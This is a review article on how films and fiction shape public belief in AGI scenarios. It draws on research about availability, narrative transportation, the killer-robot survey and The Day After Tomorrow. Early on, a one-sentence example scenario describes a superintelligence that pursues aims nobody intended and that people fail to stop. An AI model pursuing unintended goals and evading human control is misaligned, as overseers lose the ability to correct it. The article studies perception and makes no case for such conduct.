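# How fictional portrayals shape the perceived credibility of AGI scenarios

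## What an AGI scenario is, and how fiction could change belief in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI scenario describes a possible chain of events that leads to such systems and continues after they arrive. Researchers, companies and governments use these scenarios to think about the future. Most readers of these scenarios have already seen films and television series about intelligent machines, and in many of those the machines turn on their makers. Some commentators think this leaves people too ready to believe warnings about AI. Others think it makes a serious forecast look like a film plot, so people dismiss it. Both effects could occur, since different people may react to the same film differently.

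### AGI, superintelligence and scenarios

The definition above is one of many. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), there is no agreed definition, and many come from the companies that build the systems, which tend to define AGI by the strengths of their own models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by people, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level or above.

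The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, until 2116. Forecasters have since moved their dates much closer to the present, but the 69-year gap shows that comparing two forecasts "of AGI" can mislead if the forecasters meant different things by the term.

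Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many scenarios go from AGI to superintelligence. For example, a company builds a system that can do the work of its own researchers and sets thousands of copies to work on the next system. Within two years, they produce a superintelligence. It pursues aims that nobody intended, and people fail to stop it. The story would still be an AGI scenario if the superintelligence cured diseases instead.

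A scenario forecast is a scenario that its author offers as a best guess about what will happen. Other authors only want readers to prepare for the scenario they describe. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the contingencies used by defence planners, who prepare responses to an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. A reader can therefore think a scenario is unlikely but still worth planning for.

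### Credence and the arithmetic of a chain

Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. Because a scenario is a chain, a reader's credence in the whole depends on the links. For two events A and B the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. Suppose a reader gives 80% to AGI arriving by 2040 and, assuming that it does arrive, 10% to a catastrophe that follows from it. The reader's credence in the two together should be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8%. The combination can never be more probable than either event alone. Each event that an author adds to a scenario leaves it less probable than before, or at best equally probable, although people often judge the reverse (the conjunction fallacy).

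Now suppose the reader watches a film and raises the second number to 20%. The product doubles to 16%, but the reader's view of when AGI will arrive has not changed. A second reader, who began at 40% and 10%, could also double the product, from 4% to 8%, if the film convinced them that AGI was twice as likely to arrive. An interviewer who asks both readers only about the combined outcome will see it double each time and cannot tell which belief the film changed.

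Survey questions can also include conditions that are easy to overlook. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University how likely AI was to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think catastrophe unlikely overall.

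### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Reports on fiction and technology often speak of an effect on "attitudes". The word can cover any of these:

- belief that a technology will arrive ("How likely is AGI by 2040?")
- belief that it will do harm ("If AGI arrives, how likely is a catastrophe?")
- worry ("How worried are you about AGI?")
- support for a policy ("Should the government restrict the development of AGI?")

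Only the first two are credences. Worry depends on probability, but also on how bad the outcome would be, how near it feels and how anxious the person is in general. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance may worry about it more than someone who gives it 50%. Policy support is even further from a credence, because it also depends on the cost of the policy and trust in whoever would carry it out. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about officials and investors, who may accept the same forecast but choose differently because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ.

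Experiments show that a story can change how close an issue feels and how much people support related policies by different amounts. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to research training. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story on the same issue, co-writing made the problem feel closer to participants' own lives by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread). Support for related policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security, though part of that difference may come from the second experiment's longer and finer set of questions.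 Neither topic was AI risk, but the results show that measuring closeness alone can miss differences in how persuasive stories are.

A film could also leave someone's credence at 30% but make them much surer of it. The Harvard researchers asked respondents for a probability and for how sure they were of their answers, and changes in the two correlated at only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

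### How fiction might raise credence

One proposal is that films make an event seem more probable by making it easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) describes how people judge the frequency or probability of something by how readily examples or associations come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to search for by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters.

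A machine takeover cannot be counted the way letters can, so a study of how people predict future events is a closer comparison. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) found that, before the 1976 American presidential election, students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Asking students to explain the victory as well did not add to the effect, so imagining it seems to have been enough. In a second experiment, on college football, imagining a good season raised predictions of an invitation to a major end-of-season game but not predictions of the team's record, so the effect is not automatic even for predictions of this kind.

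In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner applies the idea of availability to AI. He argues that history contains few examples of a technology threatening everyone, so experts and the public draw on fictional ones. Drezner does not measure this effect, but an experiment could test it. If the argument is right, a film about robot armies should raise belief in that scenario more than belief in, say, an AI-designed disease, and the effect should be largest among viewers who afterwards find the robots easy to picture. Availability should also leave people too sceptical of dangers that nobody has filmed.

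Fiction can also change belief through narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, reasoned that readers whose attention, feelings and mental images are all on the plot are less able or less willing to argue with what the story implies. They gave 97 students a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some students received it laid out as a newspaper report, others as a short story from a fiction magazine. The more absorbed readers judged such violence more frequent than the less absorbed did (11.35 against 10.26 on the researchers' index). Whether the account was presented as news or fiction had no effect on absorption and almost none on belief. If that holds for films about AI, knowing that a film is made up does little to stop it from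 changing a viewer's beliefs.

Green and Brock partly ruled out the possibility that people who already think the world is violent are simply more absorbed by violent stories. In a later experiment, they told some readers to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, which reduced both absorption and agreement with the story. They found it harder to observe whether absorbed readers argued less with the story. When they asked readers to list their thoughts, many wrote reactions like "Horrifying", which neither support nor oppose a claim. They then asked readers to mark anything in the text that rang false, and absorbed readers marked less. A convincing test for AGI scenarios would combine both methods by disrupting the absorption of randomly chosen viewers, then checking whether they raise more objections and report lower credences.

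In experiments reviewed in *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), readers adopted general claims from fiction more readily than details of the invented world. This suggests that people who watch a film about a rogue computer would not come to believe that the computer exists, but might come to believe that powerful machines tend to rebel.

Stories have only a limited effect on belief. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a small but real correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it. Some stories have no measurable effect. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people an episode of *The X-Files* full of secret plots and found no increase in conspiracy beliefs, either in their first sample or in a larger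 second one. Absorption may also matter less than it seems. When Ashkinaze and colleagues modelled how their stories changed policy views, most of the effect they could trace came through participants' sense that the issue touched their own lives, and none came through absorption alone. They did not randomly assign this sense of personal relevance, so the result only hints at what caused the change.

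Availability and transportation can change beliefs within an evening, while cultivation takes years. According to cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed in the 1970s, long exposure to media shapes beliefs about the real world. A single film's failure to change beliefs is therefore not evidence against the theory. Later researchers have applied it to single genres, including science fiction. Someone who has watched talking computers in hundreds of episodes may come to see them as an ordinary part of the future. This would probably affect belief that AGI will arrive more than belief that it will be harmful, because some fictional machines are kind and others murderous, but nearly all of them work. Researchers can compare the beliefs of heavy viewers with those of light viewers of the same age and education, but a difference would be weak evidence by itself,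 since people who already expect intelligent machines may choose to watch more science fiction. A better test follows the same people for years to see whether the viewing or the belief comes first.

### How fiction might lower credence

In dismissal by association, a person hears a forecast, notices that it resembles a film, and concludes that it won't happen. This requires very little viewing and no absorption in a story. Drezner quotes a jibe by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided those concerned with AI safety into people with addressable worries about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The joke implies that a film made some people believe in the danger, and it encourages everyone else to doubt it. Campaigners have also complained about the association. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the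 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recalls that every article about its early work "had a Terminator in it".

A joke and a recollection show that people compare AGI forecasts to fiction, but not that the comparison changes anyone's mind. Doubters may make it only after they have rejected a forecast for other reasons. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same forecast and telling a random half that it resembles a film. If that half found the forecast less credible, the difference would be dismissal by association, provided the remark contained no new information about AI. Green and Brock's finding about labels does not answer this question, because their readers absorbed the message of a story they knew was fiction, whereas this forecast is presented as fact and only resembles fiction.

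Such an experimenter would need to look at more than the average change in credence. If the remark brings a vivid disaster to mind for some people and gives others a reason to laugh, credence could rise by ten points in one group and fall by ten in another of the same size, leaving the mean unchanged.

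## The killer-robot survey experiment and surveys of science-fiction viewers

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. In the early 2010s, several groups began to press for a treaty banning them, under the name Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and news outlets illustrated the story with scenes from *The Terminator*. Some commentators concluded that Hollywood had taught the public to fear these weapons. *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, quotes one of them, Joshua Foust, who attributed part of the concern to American science fiction. People make the same claim about AGI forecasts, but for weapons, two researchers tested it on a national sample.

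### The experiment on wording and question order

*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, published by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter in International Studies Quarterly in 2018, reports an experiment in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Respondents gave their views on autonomous weapons and marked which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several with killer robots. Some respondents read about "killer robots", and others read about autonomous weapons in neutral terms. Half answered the film questions before the weapons questions, and the other half afterwards. Someone who had just ticked *The Terminator* would have it in mind when asked about weapons, so a difference between the halves would show how a reminder of fiction affects opinions.

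Young and Carpenter report in their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, that neither change made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier look at the wording test, Carpenter had also found that support for the ban campaign stayed the same whether the question used the campaign's name or called it a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. If about 500 people saw each version, chance alone can produce a gap of around six percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a real shift of three or four. The results do count against the large effect that the campaign's critics had assumed.

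The results differed among avid viewers. People who had seen many of the films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and even more likely if they had answered the film questions first. The summary calls the effect among fans strong but gives no number, and it says that fans are a small part of the population. Searching through many groups can turn up a chance effect in a small one. That is less of a concern here because, according to a Hungarian review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), an effect of familiarity with the genre was one of four hypotheses that Young and Carpenter tested.

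Young and Carpenter controlled who got the film questions first, so the reminder plausibly caused the extra opposition among reminded fans. But they did not control who had watched the films, so fans might oppose the weapons because of what they have seen, or because of some trait that also draws them to science fiction. Pintér also reports that viewers of frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. The content of the films may explain that difference, but so may the tastes of the people who choose them.

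Varying the question order tests only whether bringing films to mind changes people's answers. If nearly every American already knows what the Terminator is, people in both halves of the sample had that knowledge before the survey, and comparing their answers cannot show what effect it had on their opinions over the years.

Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Overall, 55% opposed the weapons. Carpenter's breakdown in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* shows that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. That pattern would be strange if the opposition came mainly from people who confuse films with reality, although educated people may also watch more science fiction.

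Drezner has since brought a simplified version of the study into the debate about AGI, citing Carpenter and Young for the idea that fictional tropes frame the conversation and prime the audience. Their experiment found no such effect on the audience as a whole. It also measured opposition to a type of weapon, which is a policy attitude, rather than how likely people think a scenario is.

### Campaigners, journalists and the dispute with Horowitz

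To find out why people used the label "killer robots" if it did not frighten the public, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and took part in campaign events as an observer for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from the period, she wrote that most comparisons with science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers, and that campaign groups made fewer. Still, the campaign's website carried a 2014 piece by Mary Wareham titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Carpenter also noticed that science-fiction jokes eased arguments that might otherwise have turned ugly and gave people on opposite sides a shared sense of being nerds.

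A film reference can attract a journalist or relax a meeting without changing anyone's mind about the weapons or making them more afraid. Carpenter thought the term "killer robots" did affect media coverage, but concluded that the campaign was channelling a concern the public already had. In a 2010 study summarised by Pintér, the communication researcher Jenny Kitzinger drew on interviews, documents and media research and called science fiction an alibi. She argued that scientists who attribute public worry to films can set the worry aside without answering it.

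Carpenter's survey also started a debate about what survey questions can measure. The political scientist Michael Horowitz put a version of her question to a convenience sample and got a similar result, with 48% against autonomous weapons, 38% for and 15% unsure. He then told other respondents, in some versions, that the weapons would protect American troops, and in others that they were more effective than the alternatives, or no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offended the "public conscience", a standard in the law of war that campaigners had invoked.

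Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had led his respondents by presenting possible advantages of autonomous weapons as facts and leaving out civilian deaths and malfunctions. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had described weapons that turned on their masters. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers in their own words. Horowitz replied that he had left out a version with inferior weapons because her survey had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He argued that most people have thought little about the subject, so their answers may change once politicians start to debate it. He added that a plain question is also biased, because people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

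Carpenter is right that a question with built-in advantages cannot measure what people think before anyone has argued with them, but Horowitz is also right that their first answer may not predict what they think afterwards. Researchers designing surveys on AGI face the same choice. The same person may give different answers to a question that describes a takeover in detail and one that asks about "catastrophe", and neither answer is automatically their true opinion.

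The exchange also suggests that information about what these weapons would do changes people's views of them. That information had a clear effect, while the name had no detectable one. Later experiments fit this. In *Algorithmic Aversion*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons make more errors than weapons under human control. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, while it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

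Films could still matter in this way if they make viewers think machines are prone to error. Researchers have suggested that films have an influence more often than they have measured it. *Adopting AI* (2023) names *The Terminator* as one factor "potentially at play" in Americans' low support for autonomous weapons, but its surveys did not test whether films had any effect. Average support in those surveys rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question described a severe situation. Bode (2024) says in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that relatively little is known about whether stories about AI influence public opinion.

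### Believing that a technology will arrive

Brewer and Cuddy (2025) came closer to measuring credence by asking about two technologies that do not exist. Mind uploading would transfer a human mind to a computer, and terraforming would make another planet habitable. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults rated how likely people were to develop each one, from very unlikely (0) to very likely (3). The average ratings were 1.76 for mind uploading and 1.72 for terraforming, slightly above the midpoint of 1.5. The questions gave no date, so someone who expected terraforming only centuries from now could still answer "very likely".

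Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction. Those who watched at least a few times a month rated how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. The survey measured narrative transportation as the average of these two ratings, again from 0 to 3. When analyzed separately, science-fiction viewing and narrative transportation were each associated with a stronger belief that the technologies would arrive. Total time spent watching television and films was not, which suggests that genre matters more than viewing time.

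Brewer and Cuddy then put viewing and absorption into the same statistical model, together with attention to science news and background traits such as age, education and religion. Viewing no longer predicted belief directly, but absorption did. With the other measures equal, each extra point of absorption went with a rise in belief of .09 for mind uploading and .16 for terraforming. Going from no absorption to the maximum therefore went with a rise of about .27 for mind uploading and .48 for terraforming, which is about half the distance from one answer on the belief scale to the next.

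They also report an indirect path, in which people who watch more are more absorbed and people who are more absorbed believe more. Its size is a product:

indirect effect = (absorption per point of viewing) × (belief per point of absorption)

The first factor can be roughly calculated from their result for a different question, support for terraforming. The indirect effect there was .15 and the second factor was .20, so the first must have been about .75. The first factor is the same whichever attitude comes at the end of the path, so multiplying it by .09 and .16 gives indirect effects on belief of about .07 for mind uploading and .12 for terraforming, for each extra point of viewing.

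The scoring produced part of this path. Anyone who watched less than a few times a month automatically received zero for absorption, so viewing and absorption had to rise together to some extent. The path could also run backwards. Someone who already thinks terraforming possible may find a series about settlers on Mars more absorbing than someone who thinks it absurd. The model's coefficients would be the same in either case, because Brewer and Cuddy measured everything in a single survey.

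Frequent viewers were more supportive of developing mind uploading, with a direct coefficient of .27, but viewing had no direct link with the belief that it would happen.

### How frightening films and favourable viewers can go together

In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware surveyed 1,900 American adults about AI. According to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, 67% of frequent science-fiction viewers thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch science fiction. Avid viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society than harm it. A 2015 survey by Liang and Lee seems to contradict this. Pintér reports that, in their nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after controlling for demographic differences.

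Both results can be true of the same viewers. Liang and Lee measured fear, while the Delaware researchers asked about support for development, and a person may think AI is powerful enough to be both dangerous and worth having. Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues found this combination in attitudes to human gene editing in *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*. In their survey of 1,600 Americans, people who paid more attention to science fiction thought that both the benefits and the harms of gene editing were more likely. Respondents rated specific outcomes, such as cures for disease or unintended health problems, from "not at all likely" to "certain", so their answers are close to credences about what the technology would do.

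Viewers also see different kinds of machines, and a question about how often someone watches science fiction doesn't separate the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* from the helpful android Data in *Star Trek*. Pintér reports that when Nader and colleagues (2022) asked Americans about AI in particular films and games, they mostly judged the portrayals to be both positive and negative. Even a grim film may create interest in the technology it shows. Brewer and Cuddy cite Kirby's research on *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 film that presented virtual reality as horror but generated enthusiasm for developing it.

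What people read and talk about may determine which of these impressions prevails. The Delaware team tested this by following a panel over several months of 2020. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that science-fiction viewing was related to changes in support for AI only in combination with other habits. Viewers who also followed technology news became more supportive of AI, while those who often discussed technology with other people became less supportive. The news result is plausible because 55% of the coverage in that period presented AI as social progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control.

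Although the news was mostly favourable, Pintér reports that 13% of respondents described AI in their own words as something that might get out of control, while 9% described it as progress. Science fiction came up in 11% of responses, with examples such as the Terminator and HAL. The fears may have come from a source other than the news, such as films, but the figures cannot rule out other explanations, such as a general tendency to remember bad news better than good.

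### Why a gap between viewers and non-viewers does not reveal its cause

Films with no influence at all could have produced the 12-point gap in the Delaware survey. Suppose that half of all Americans are enthusiastic about technology. Of the enthusiasts, 70% watch science fiction and 76% favour developing AI. Of everyone else, 30% watch it and 46% favour developing AI. Suppose also that, within each group, viewers and non-viewers have exactly the same opinions. Enthusiasts then make up 70% of viewers and 30% of non-viewers, so the shares in favour of AI are

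viewers: 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 46% = 67%

non-viewers: 0.3 × 76% + 0.7 × 46% = 55%

This example reproduces the survey's figures even though no film has changed anyone's opinion. Researchers can guard against this error by comparing viewers and non-viewers who are equally enthusiastic, but only if they have measured enthusiasm. Controlling for age, sex and education only partly corrects for it. Films could also appear harmful for a similar reason. Anxious people may watch more films about rebellious machines, which could produce Liang and Lee's correlation even if the films made no one anxious.

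In the panel that Brewer and colleagues analysed, viewing science fiction on its own did not predict a later change of opinion. This is evidence against a strong, uniform effect over a few months, but weaker evidence against slow cultivation over many years. Even panel results can be misleading if another trait, such as curiosity about machines, leads people first to watch the films and later to change their view of AI. Pintér found few experiments that directly measured the effect of science fiction on attitudes, and no long-term studies.

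### Imagining a takeover and expecting one

None of these questionnaires asked about AGI. Pintér's review covers English-language research published up to 2025 and describes no survey that compares how probable viewers and non-viewers think AGI is. Brewer and Cuddy's two questions are the nearest substitute for a measure of belief that AGI will arrive. The nearest evidence of what people think would follow is a set of interviews.

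For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none studying science or engineering, in two rounds, from October 2021 to April 2022 and from October 2024 to February 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, whether or not they thought it likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected. For the bad future, many students immediately mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third of the sample used a title as shorthand for the whole scenario. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, often with robots doing the housework.

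Students who could easily imagine these futures did not necessarily expect them. Two students thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the others saw a grain of truth that films had greatly exaggerated. Students tended to put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. They often noticed that an image had come from a film and found it less credible for that reason, whereas availability alone would make such vivid disasters seem likely. One student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* had been her first thoughts, but that on reflection she did not think things would happen that way.

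The interviews also show that it is hard to find people whom films have not reached. Fifteen of the 60 interviewees said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven mentioned it anyway. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it. If that is common, comparing viewers with non-viewers understates science fiction's influence, because the non-viewers have picked up its plots from jokes and conversation. It also weakens the evidence from the open answers in Young and Carpenter's survey, since people who do not name films as a reason may still be drawing on them. However, mentioning science fiction does not prove that it influenced someone. Pintér cites a 2008 study by Hughes and Kitzinger, in which people in British focus groups on new technologies often referred to science fiction ironically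 or critically.

A few of the Budapest students found the films' constant gloom excessive and became more positive about AI as a result. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because these resemble the plot of a film, but they offer this as an implication of the interviews and did not test it.

By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or similar systems and relied less on films when describing what they expected. Some thought these systems showed how exaggerated the films had been. Others drew the opposite conclusion and wondered what would follow if a machine could already converse so well. The last interviews took place in February 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so students who placed the worst futures a century or two away might now choose a nearer date.

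## Experiments in which people watch a film or read a story

By deciding at random who watches what, experimenters can separate the effects of films from the traits of the people who choose them, which surveys of science-fiction viewers cannot do. Enthusiasts and sceptics are then spread roughly evenly across the groups, so any later difference in opinion comes from the film or from chance. Experiments with full-length films require each participant to give up an evening, and the best-known one on robots is small.

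### A friendly robot, and the same questions two weeks later

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students from introductory social science classes to watch one of two films from the summer of 2012. Of the 56 students in the final analysis, 29 saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory who befriends his care robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film without robots in which journalists interview a man who says he is building a time machine. Narrative transportation, or absorption in the story, was almost equal in the two groups, so it cannot explain the results that followed.

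After the screening, everyone rated statements from 1 to 5. Some measured how clear an idea they had of robots that help the elderly ("I could name several chores..."). Others measured how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one. About 16 days later they answered the same questions online. Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of such robots, by 1.00 point straight afterwards and by 0.97 at the second survey. Their willingness to use one was higher by only 0.16 and then 0.12, differences that could easily be due to chance. Because the sample was so small, the margin of error on 0.16 is about half a point either way, so the film may have made students noticeably more willing to use a robot, or slightly less willing.

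Appel and colleagues still conclude that the film led to greater acceptance, because they found an indirect path. The film made the idea of a robot clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted them better, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30. Their model also contains three other routes from the film to willingness, and the four add up to the overall difference:

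0.30 + 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.24 = 0.16

The negative term arises because, among students with equally clear ideas, those who had seen the robot film felt that robots suited them somewhat less. That estimate is too uncertain to take seriously, but it shows how one path can be statistically significant when the overall effect is close to zero. Random assignment also determined only which film students saw, not how well they felt robots suited them. That feeling correlated with willingness at 0.82, so the two sets of questions may have measured almost the same attitude.

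There is convincing evidence that people who watched a film in which a robot cooks and cleans for an old man understood better what such a robot would do, and still did two weeks later. The availability heuristic would predict that this clearer picture also made such robots seem more likely to arrive, but the experiment could not test that, because the questionnaire presented it to both groups as a fact that service robots "will be widely used" within a few years. Appel and colleagues add that a film about dangerous technology might have had more negative effects than this gentle one.

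In an experiment by Rapp and colleagues (2014), readers picked up information from stories and used it to answer questions about the real world, but they did so less when the story was fantastic than when it was set somewhere ordinary. A strange setting may therefore offer some protection against a story's influence. It is less clear whether this holds when a fantastic story depicts something that scientists seriously forecast.

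### *The Day After Tomorrow* and belief in climate change

The best evidence on that comes from Roland Emmerich's 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. In the film, global warming shuts down the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards, a tidal wave drowns Manhattan, and a new ice age covers the Northern Hemisphere almost at once. Scientists thought warming might weaken or stop the current, but not that temperatures could plunge within moments. Viewers thus saw a wildly exaggerated version of a serious forecast. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* and then reads about AGI is in roughly the same position.

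In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 301 people in a cinema foyer in Norwich, England, using nearly identical questionnaires before and after the film. Only 5% had come because of an interest in the climate or the environment, while most had come because they liked the trailer. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But viewers also came to think it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). Both shifts are small, though larger than chance would usually produce. About 26% of viewers became more concerned about climate change, 12% became less concerned and 61% did not change. Viewers also worried more about radioactive waste and the loss of species, so part of the effect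 was a general unease about the environment.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), a larger German study of 1,118 cinema-goers in six cities, found a sharper fall in belief. The share who called global climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% before the film to 25.7% afterwards. Most of those who changed their answer moved only one step down, to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. But of the 99 people who had called it improbable beforehand, 51 called it probable afterwards.

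The top category lost 247 people and gained 69. Some of this movement would occur in any survey that asks the same people twice, because answers vary by chance and people at the top of a scale can only move down. But chance variation alone would move about as many people into the top category as out of it.

About four-fifths of the German viewers thought the film exaggerated but was sound at its core, about a tenth thought it purely fictional, and another tenth thought it an accurate account of the science. These answers do not fit the explanation that viewers simply dismissed the subject as Hollywood nonsense. Reusswig and colleagues suggest instead that viewers became less sure climate change would happen because they had expected slow warming, mostly in distant countries, and the film showed sudden cold in rich ones. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but their question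 allowed for it, because it asked about "global climate change" without a date or a description. A viewer who expected as much warming as before, but who now took the phrase to mean an instant ice age, would have given a lower answer. The same could happen in a survey on AGI. If people are asked about an "AI catastrophe" after a film about a robot war, they may judge how likely a robot war is rather than AI catastrophes in general.

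A month after seeing the film, 11 of the British viewers joined discussion groups, where most thought its events were impossible or very unlikely. One asked how anyone could "freeze the world in a day". Another would have taken the film more seriously if it had been clear "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and several said they would have trusted the BBC more. Detail can make even a modest story harder to believe. In the experiment on research cuts, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the fixed 14-month wait for a specialist helped people imagine the consequences but also gave them a specific claim to reject.

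Some of the loss of certainty lasted. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of their viewers about four weeks later and could match around 100 to their earlier answers. In this group, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 on the telephone. The number who thought it rather improbable rose from 4 to 7 to 11. Concern seems to have been less durable. Members of the Norwich groups said the urgency they had felt soon gave way to everyday life, although 11 volunteers are too few to generalise from.

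Support for action did not fall along with belief. When the German viewers had to choose the film's main message, 82% picked the need to save the climate. The German viewers also left more optimistic that people could still do something about it. After the Norwich screenings, 44% of viewers said they would try to do more than they already did.

Neither study had a comparison group, nor did the Harvard audience survey on AI risk. Filling in the same form twice in one evening may change people's answers, and viewers who guess the study's purpose may try to seem concerned. That could explain the rise in concern, but it explains the fall in belief poorly, because viewers trying to please climate researchers would be unlikely to say they were less sure that the climate was changing.

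### Why American viewers seemed to move the other way

In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz commissioned a national survey a week before the film opened and another four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. The resulting article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), describes a considerable effect on how viewers saw the risk. Leiserowitz's later essay, in *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. More than 80% of viewers expected global warming to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more convinced that climate change was real, even after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences. A third survey, four months after the release, looked for lasting effects, but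 the essay gives no figures from it.

Americans chose whether to see the film, so these gaps may partly exist because those who went were already more worried about the climate. Leiserowitz's controls would not fully remove this effect. In the German study, 36% of the audience gave interest in the climate as one of their motives for going.

In the United States, viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could stop the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age. This difference is harder to explain by who chose to see the film, because few people would have held that belief beforehand. The film depicts exactly these events, so some viewers probably got the belief from it.

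The studies in the three countries can therefore all be right. A film may persuade people that the strange events it shows are possible while making them less certain of the broader forecast behind it. A film about a robot uprising would then be one that could raise belief in such uprisings while lowering belief that advanced AI will cause serious harm, especially among viewers who had been picturing something less dramatic. National differences may matter too. Before watching, nine in ten German viewers thought climate change probable, which left little room for an increase.

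Leiserowitz presents the American findings as proof that a film can have social impact "at scale". About 10% of Americans saw the film. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised concern nationwide by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 percentage points, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect. Leiserowitz concedes that one film may not change public opinion as a whole.

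### Dystopian stories and the justification of violence

The strongest randomized evidence of an effect concerns politics. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults hired online and about 700 students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes children fight to the death, and then watched scenes from the film. A control group saw nothing. In the first experiment, another group received *Divergent*, a similar story. Everyone then rated various actions against a government seen as unjust on a slider from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable).

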